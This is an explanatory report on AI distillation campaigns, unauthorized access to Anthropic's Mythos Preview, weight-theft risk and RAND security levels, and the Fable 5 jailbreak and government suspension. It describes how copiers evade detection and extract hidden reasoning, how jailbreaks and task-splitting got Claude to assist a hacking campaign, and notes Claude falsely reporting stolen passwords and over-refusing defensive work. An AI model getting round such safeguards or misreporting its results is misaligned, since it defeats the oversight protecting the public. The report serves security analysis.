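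Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a copy. This is clearly true of classifiers and account monitoring, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A model trained on answers that include refusals would learn to refuse some requests itself, but a copier is paying for useful answers and has every reason to discard the refusals. The copy's developer can still add its own refusal training, as Z.ai said it did. The weak resistance that testers found in GLM-5.3 and K3 therefore can't be blamed entirely on distillation, because their developers also decided how much effort to put into safeguards.

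### How much of Chinese progress it explains

Anthropic said in February that Chinese developers' rapid advances relied "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI went further and called distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' development. They cited the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but that evidence doesn't support the claim. The size of a campaign shows that a company thought the data worth having, but it doesn't show how much worse the company's model would have been without it.

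As EconoTimes points out, the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. One test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data and compare the two. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results.

The amount of copied data doesn't show how much the copying helped, either. Copied answers go into the later stages of training, where a much smaller amount of good data can make a big difference, so the billions of tokens in the advisory could matter even though developers first train a large model on trillions of tokens of general text. The advisory's figure may also be too low. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would total about 150 billion.

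ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, offers a rough comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. If the report is accurate, people at ByteDance thought distillation saved a meaningful amount of time, but the company still considered it possible to manage without it. ByteDance's choice doesn't show how much time other companies saved.

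China also has many AI researchers. In a sample from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the Carnegie Endowment found that 41% of authors in 2025 worked in China and 34% in the United States. Their work may not have gone into the models in question, but these figures suggest that Chinese developers can do more than copy.

The timing of 2026 is perhaps more informative. Copying can't begin until a model is available to query, which would help explain why open-weight models trail by several months. Yet Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview, the best model to copy, to the public, and Chinese developers still approached it on several tests within five to seven months. That is about the usual lag, so withholding the model didn't noticeably delay them. They may have learned enough from the weaker models on public sale, including GPT-5.5 from April, or they may have depended on American models less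 than the agencies believe. The evidence fits both explanations, and both are probably partly true.

### Defences and how copiers get round them

A single request from a copier usually looks innocent. Any customer might ask a model to act as an expert data analyst, but the request becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such patterns, along with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use everything their subscription allows. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them all together. Banning them one at a time achieved little because replacements appeared within hours, according to Just Security, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

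Copiers can make the pattern harder to see by sending only a few requests per user. In OpenAI's case, users sent an average of four prompts each over two days, fewer than many ordinary customers send. Alibaba, by contrast, sent nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak through about 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account. Resellers also mix copiers' requests with those of real users. Some copiers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, forwarded their own customers' questions, which makes the traffic more varied than a set of prompts written for training.

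Identity checks make accounts harder to open. Anthropic can require customers to prove who they are if it suspects that they are reselling Claude or using it from a country where it isn't sold, and it bans those who fail. The check is less useful against someone who has stolen a legitimate company's credentials. It doesn't help when a copier buys conversations that someone else has already had, as SenseTime did. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this trade as harder to stop than direct attacks. The developer may see only normal use by a paying customer, who may not know that an intermediary is saving and selling the conversation.

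Hiding a model's reasoning makes each stolen answer less useful. Claude shows only a summary of its reasoning, and the full version stays encrypted. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of tricking the model into revealing its full reasoning. But Moonshot and DeepSeek got past an earlier form of this protection, and OpenAI had to fix a similar weakness, which it says other developers' models share. One copier tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign around the few that worked. Even if the reasoning were perfectly hidden, a copier could still collect the final answers and use the model to grade work or write tasks.

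The American agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. This could work because spoiled data is harder to notice than a ban. However, the agencies say that Chinese firms check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing why, which could be dangerous if the customer were using them to repair software.

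Anthropic's early results suggest that its defences help. According to EconoTimes, the company reported in an October update that they cut both the data copiers obtained and the reasoning tokens they extracted by 90% to 99%. The classifiers blocked harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, though some developers had to change how their software connects to Claude. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all three campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February, while a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. Anthropic has also found that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The company can count only the copying it detects, so its figures probably miss many of the conversations that copiers buy from others.

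## Stolen access and stolen weights

Restriction may have protected Mythos Preview from distillation, but it did not keep outsiders from using the model. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it.

### The group that used Mythos Preview

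The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used that member's credentials and found the model using data from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. The guess would probably have been useless without the contractor's login.

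Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so it almost certainly could use the model in April. Most other details, including the starting date and what the group did, depend on that person's account. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the source seems to be the contractor's employee whose access the group used. Such a person would know how the group got in but would have a strong reason to make the episode sound harmless.

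The source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* gives only one example, "building simple websites". The group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice, which is less reassuring than if it had no interest in them. Anthropic's classifiers screened for misuse, and a request for a simple website would not reveal that the user was unauthorized. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which nobody seems to have confirmed.

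Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* noted that the company had not confirmed how widely or for how long outsiders had used the model, or whether they had found any software flaws with it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any findings since then, so it is still unclear when the access ended.

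The Next Web considered this a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. The group apparently didn't break into Anthropic's own systems, which partly excuses the company, but Anthropic chose its contractors and decided what they could access.

### Why each new partner adds risk

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said the leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and argued that every added organisation made a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

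Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose 500 people have access, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of sharing or losing a login. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 2,000 people it is about 86%. These numbers are invented, and real people's mistakes are not independent, but the example shows why vetting can make each person fairly trustworthy without making the whole group safe.

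Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the June expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations and added industries such as power, healthcare and communications. That total does not include everyone who could leak access. The April group got in through a company that evaluated models for Anthropic and may not have been a partner in Project Glasswing.

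A small programme can also leave out useful defenders and still let in a few determined hobbyists. Tech Brew points out that the Discord group had the model when CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, did not.

Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He gave no evidence, but the lack of a known case isn't very reassuring. The Discord group's access became known because one person talked to a reporter, which a spy agency's staff would be much less likely to do.

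Criminals have started to automate stealing access to other models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, while the models' owners pay for the computing. A login for a restricted model would presumably be worth more to such a group than an ordinary exposed model.

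### Why stolen weights are worse

A developer can end stolen access once it finds out. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access to Mythos in June after a US export order, while some early testers such as Cisco kept theirs. Anthropic could not have cut off ENISA this way if the agency had held a copy of the weights.

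A thief who has a copy of the weights permanently escapes the developer's monitoring and bans, and can remove the refusal training, as users of open-weight models do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. A criminal might sell or publish it, but a state would probably keep it secret, and the developer might never learn of the theft.

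Selling a public version probably makes the weights harder to protect. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a thief who copied the public version's weights would have most or all of the restricted one. A popular model also has to run in more places. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise weights in a chip's memory, notes that developers usually train models in tightly controlled facilities but serve customers from a mix of rented chips and shared data centres. The launch of Fable 5 in June may therefore have increased the risk of theft even if its safeguards worked perfectly.

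No theft of a leading closed-weight model's weights seems to have become public, but weights have leaked. RAND (2024), the American research institute, cites two leaks of models that were among the best of their day, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, though it considers one of them debatable. Both companies had given the weights to selected outsiders. Most Glasswing partners, by contrast, only send requests to a service, so they have no weights to leak.

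A lack of publicly known thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also says the most persistent attackers usually go undiscovered for years.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gave developers and governments a shared vocabulary for discussing weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including senior staff at leading AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, tampering with suppliers and a military takeover of the building. The report includes a method if there was evidence of its real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for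 cases that were not public.

RAND then rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably too difficult for attackers up to the level of organised criminals and company insiders, but feasible for capable states. The April group used much more ordinary methods. RAND's list includes both exposed credentials and vendors with access to information.

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker:

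| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins and a record of who accessed what |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with all copies monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, and software that makes the weights hard to copy |
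| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | More than RAND thought possible in 2024 |

SL4 is meant to stop operations that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the rare ones to which the same state gives its best people and tools. The level a developer needs therefore depends on how badly a state wants the model. A state that spends years collecting zero-days might well give top priority to stealing a model that finds them, and then SL4 would not be enough.

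The levels are only a rough guide. RAND says they are not a complete standard or a set of rules to comply with. Its experts disagreed more about what states can do than what criminals can do. RAND also thought its assessment might understate the threat, partly because capable attackers probably have methods that nobody else knows about.

### What developers have achieved and promised

In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart notes that developers' security levels are not public, and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. That practice would not meet even SL2 under RAND's scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there are no standard external audits of developers' safety frameworks, so the public mostly has to rely on what the companies disclose.

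Anthropic says it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, the company's own label, for relevant models in May 2025. Its policy from that month requires an ASL-3 model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal the weights, but does not commit the company to stopping states. The standard is closest in ambition to RAND's SL3.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained why it would not promise more on its own. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Under its old policy, the company had committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the company's new argument that some of these commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind.

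Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that could automate top-level research. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally, but its own plans include "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers. The policy's thresholds don't seem to include hacking ability itself, so the SL4 recommendation would not apply to a model like Mythos Preview because of its exploit writing alone.

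The argument about falling behind is weaker for security than for most other precautions. A developer that delays a release loses sales, and the benefits go mostly to other people. But a developer that protects its weights also protects its own investment. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and a competitor with stolen weights could sell the same product almost immediately. Still, strict security slows down researchers who work with the weights every day, and a company can't expect to outspend a determined state. I think Anthropic is right that SL5 is beyond what a company can do alone, but that claim is less convincing for SL4.

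Governments have asked for security but have not settled on a level for every developer. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes information security among its practices for the most advanced models. In the United States, Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest level. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, expects attackers with fewer resources to become more dangerous as AI models help them, which would make each of RAND's levels harder to maintain.

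RAND has since become more optimistic about SL5, at least for running trained models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes facilities that could run them at that level using proven technology. These facilities would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited outside connections, software that operators can't freely change and tight restrictions on who may enter. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor fit for a mass-market product such as Fable 5, but might suit a restricted model, whose vetted customers might accept a slower service.

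In an October test, AI agents belonging to outside researchers at a group called Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including pay details and internal messages. The company said they had not reached the weights, source code or customers' conversations.

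Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. That was a much better response than in April, when the Discord group apparently used the model for two weeks. The incident is also evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights apart from its office systems, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would fare against a state attacker, who would have more than 12 hours and would not report the break-in.

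### How long it takes to copy a model

The size of the file is one of the defender's main advantages. If a model has N parameters stored at b bytes each, and the connection carries R bits per second, copying it takes

t = 8Nb / R

seconds, because a byte contains eight bits. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each fills 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 6.2 hours, or one night. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take about 259 days.

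This is why RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. A limit gives the developer more time to notice the copying and stop it, though it doesn't prevent an attacker from getting in. Enforcing the limit in hardware matters because an attacker who has taken over the server could switch off a limit set in its software.

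A long enough delay can also make the theft pointless. Someone who began copying a model of this size on 7 April at one megabit per second would finish on 22 December. By then, GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, would have been free to download for almost four months.

The limit can't be arbitrarily low, because the model's answers have to leave as well. One megabit per second is about 10.8 gigabytes a day, enough for roughly 2.7 billion tokens at four bytes each. Alibaba's distillation campaign alone would have used about that much at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, if each answer averaged 1,000 tokens. A public service needs a far higher limit, which leaves more room for stolen data. A restricted model with 200 customers could run under a lower limit.

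*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes the same trade-off. The defender is helped by the large size of the weights and the predictability of a language model's output, which should be text, while the huge number of legitimate requests helps the attacker. Checking whether outgoing data is what the model would have written can therefore complement a limit on the data's volume.

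Compressing the file shortens the copying time in proportion, so halving its size would cut the 259 days to about 130. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression designed for theft can significantly reduce the time needed and make success more likely. A developer that sets its limit based on the file's full size would overestimate how long it has to react.

Limits on network traffic don't stop an insider from carrying out a copy of the weights. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and lets staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 bans devices near the storage. Anthropic's July policy recommends that, once AI can automate top-level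 research, developers should have controls that even their chief executive can't get around. These measures also help against outsiders, since an attacker using an employee's account looks like an insider.

### What a thief would still need

The weights are useless without chips to run them on. RAND named computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, as the only two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model. It thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and that a thief might be able to infer it from them. Computing power is the bigger expense. An Nvidia H200, a common chip for running AI models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the 2.8-terabyte file would take about 20 of them.

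A thief would also need software to split the model across those chips and engineers to keep it working. The Discord group would probably have struggled with this. A criminal group could rent the hardware, but the owner might notice what the group was running.

Using the model would take less skill than setting it up, since even Anthropic engineers without security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview. The thief would still have to find victims and get the exploits to them.

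A thief can't learn how to build the next model from the weights alone. A separate RAND study covers the methods and design knowledge behind AI progress. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so it is much harder to protect than a single file. A competitor that stole it could train its own models without stealing the weights.

For hacking in particular, a stolen model would give most attackers only a temporary lead. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed-weight ones by 4 to 7 months, stealing a newly released model would put the thief ahead by about that long, though the thief would not share the advantage with anyone. The most valuable target is therefore a model the developer has not released, such as the "Model 2" that Anthropic was withholding in August.

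## The safeguard bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Fable 5, the public version, runs on the same weights as Mythos 5 and is restricted only by its safeguards, so someone who can get past them has no need to steal the weights. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, the US government decided that its safeguards had a serious flaw. The government's order led Anthropic to take both models offline, and Fable 5 stayed offline for almost three weeks.

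### How the classifiers work

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, and Anthropic also searches past traffic for patterns of misuse. It keeps all traffic for 30 days for this purpose, and Microsoft restricted access to the model because of that policy, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Classifiers do most of the blocking during a conversation.

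They work in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. First, a probe screens every conversation using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the conversation. Anything suspicious then goes to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful hacking requests, and the two results together determine whether to block. The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations the main model has already made, so Anthropic can run it on every conversation and save the slower, more computationally demanding check for a few.

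When the classifiers block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. A blocked attacker can therefore still get help from a capable public model, though one much weaker at this work. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 reached 40% of the available milestones, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same test, in which nobody tried to evade them. They took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, probably because the start of a long attack can look like ordinary debugging.

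Much of the difficulty is that attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block all requests for ransomware, sabotage or ways to hide from antivirus software, since these help attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks writing exploits and breaking into systems to test them. Security professionals do both every day, but the classifiers can't verify who is asking or whether they have permission. Finding flaws that other public models can also find is less risky, and Fable 5 allows some of it. The classifiers should allow routine defence, such as repairing known flaws or investigating a break-in.

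### What the safety margin costs

A simplified version of the classifier shows the trade-off. Suppose it gives each request a danger score s and blocks the request if s is at or above a threshold t. It can then make two kinds of mistake:

share of harmful requests missed = P(s < t | harmful)

share of harmless requests blocked = P(s ≥ t | harmless)

With a lower threshold t, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but catches more harmless ones. Anthropic sets the threshold low enough to catch many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier therefore reaches harmless requests, which are of little use to the attacker. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

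At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block must be lower. But the rate varies widely between users. Someone who writes letters with Fable 5 may never see a block, while a security engineer could see them all day.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that customers should compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, since Anthropic was never going to sell them Mythos 5. Being sent back to Opus 5% of the time is better than using Opus all the time. This argument works for most customers, but Fable 5 adds little for a defender outside Project Glasswing who needs the skills that the classifiers block.

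### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak rested on several rounds of testing. The most impressive numbers came from a public competition, where participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. That averages 36 seconds an attempt, so few can have involved much thought. Participants were also attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5, and they could not fully automate their attacks or go back to an earlier point after a block. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

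Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could use up to 400 conversation turns on a task and go back or start again when blocked. It completed 5% of its tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8. Many of the tasks were simple, so Anthropic did not consider the 5% a significant weakness.

Skilled people with more time did better. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The firm had developed its method against an earlier version of those safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final version. The UK's AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long attack.

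The institute's result makes Anthropic's claim less reassuring. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it unblocked most or all hacking tasks. The institute had not achieved that, but it was still making progress when Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but they had already partly failed in less time.

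### From the launch to the suspension

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. An AI hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. The government acted on a different finding. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software flaws. It also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

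Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Windows Report, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that the administration had security experts check Amazon's claims before it acted. Amazon sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud business and stood to lose from a suspension, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. The company would not discuss what it had told the government.

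At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it blocked everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, no government had previously caused a model on general sale to be suspended.

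Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also complained that the letter gave no details and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

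The officials complained that Anthropic would neither fix the bypass nor withdraw the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put the model back on sale.

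The two accounts are closer than they look. Anthropic didn't think the model had done anything dangerous, so it probably saw nothing that needed an urgent fix. But according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's findings had convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing far more dangerous abilities would soon follow. They had some reason to worry, since Anthropic had said in its launch material that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

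### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The order ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop puts the figure at 99.9%, but Anthropic's own post makes only the weaker claim. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success each time, and attempts that don't affect one another, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

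1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because the same prompt tends to fail for the same reason, and 100 blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic adds that what still gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

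The fix made the model less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often, so the launch figure of under 5% of sessions no longer applied. Within days, users complained that Fable 5 had become stricter with code and was refusing basic biology questions. Security workers had already complained in June that it blocked routine defensive work.

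Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and invited outside researchers to submit them. These changes may be more valuable than the classifier, since part of the June dispute was about who had seen which evidence.

### What the retests show

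Anthropic defended itself mainly by citing tests on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, among others, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

This is good evidence that the particular answers Amazon obtained gave attackers nothing new, since a criminal could have got them from a cheaper model without bypassing any safeguards. CyberScoop reached a similar view and called the government's decision odd because the abilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

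The retests are much weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, and had used it on easy flaws. Testing whether the technique would also have worked on hard flaws would require code with flaws that only Mythos-class models can find. If Fable 5 did not report those flaws when the technique was used, that would show that the safeguards still protected its Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic's post says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but doesn't describe such a test.

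The retests also have smaller problems. Anthropic ran them itself, while its product was off the market because of the finding. It doesn't say how many attempts each model needed, or how many false alarms accompanied the correct answers. If the flaws were already public, some models may have remembered them from training, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests. That would make the retests a poor measure of skill at finding flaws, but it would also make Fable 5's original answers less impressive.

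Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. According to Windows Report, the company maintained in June that its safeguards had stopped the researchers from generating working exploit code. In its 30 June post, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had produced a demonstration for one flaw. Both statements could be true, since a demonstration is not necessarily a usable attack, but the first gave a more favourable impression.

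The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had found inadequate two weeks earlier. I think Anthropic was right that the Amazon finding didn't justify a recall on its own. But officials still had reason to ask whether the technique would work on harder targets, and the retests don't show whether it would.

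### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The trouble arose partly because the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic now distinguishes three types by what the user gains. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request falls within the safety margin or only slightly beyond it, so the answer is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, so an attacker can move from one step of an attack to the next without finding a new bypass each time.

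Anthropic classed the Amazon finding, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, as minor. That is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's result, because its testers had obtained answers to offensive cyber questions about both finding and exploiting flaws. Fable 5 is supposed to block exploit writing. Unless those answers were of little use, the result looks more like a harmful jailbreak than a minor one.

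Anthropic has also drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a level. The assessor can't lower that level but can raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if a single answer reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

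Applied to the Amazon finding, the criteria give roughly this result:

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Answers that take even experts well beyond the tools they already have | Zero if the retests are right, since weaker models gave the same answers |
| Breadth | One technique that works on many targets or kinds of attack | Low to moderate: several flaws, but only one kind of task |
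| Ease of weaponisation | Little effort or skill in prompting needed to produce a working attack | Uncertain: the request was simple, but the result was a demonstration |
| Discoverability | A technique that is public or easy to guess | Low while Amazon and the government kept it private, higher if others could easily think of it |

Under the draft rules, a zero for capability gain makes the Amazon finding CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Nothing in the public account would clearly justify a higher rating, since the flaws were minor and Anthropic had a fix within three weeks.

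The result depends almost entirely on the zero for capability gain. An assessor who suspected that the technique would also work on harder flaws might give a 1 or a 2 instead, and the other criteria would then count. Anthropic's argument that the bypass amounted to a simple request would then weaken its case, because a simple technique is easier to use and discover. The draft scale therefore can't settle the June dispute, but it does show that the two sides disagreed about how much capability the bypass added.

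Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, before anyone else knew of it, would have greatly increased what attackers could do. Finding it today would score zero because every scanner detects it. By this logic, the free release of GLM-5.3 in August made many possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 less severe, since attackers could then get much of the same help without a bypass.

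### A bypass that led to real attacks

No known attack followed from the Amazon finding. The clearest case of a bypass leading to attacks came earlier and involved weaker models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on companies and government agencies. The attackers hid their purpose by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and giving Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

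The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The attackers needed few people. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with humans making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

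Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over about ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts and warned the victims. By then the group had already broken into some of the organisations.

The attackers relied largely on existing hacking tools, so a test like Anthropic's June retests might have found little new in Claude's individual answers. The harm came from using familiar techniques quickly against many targets. The draft severity scale can account for this, because capability gain includes speeding up experts as well as teaching them something new. An assessor who only asked whether another model could have given the same answer would miss the harm from speed and scale.

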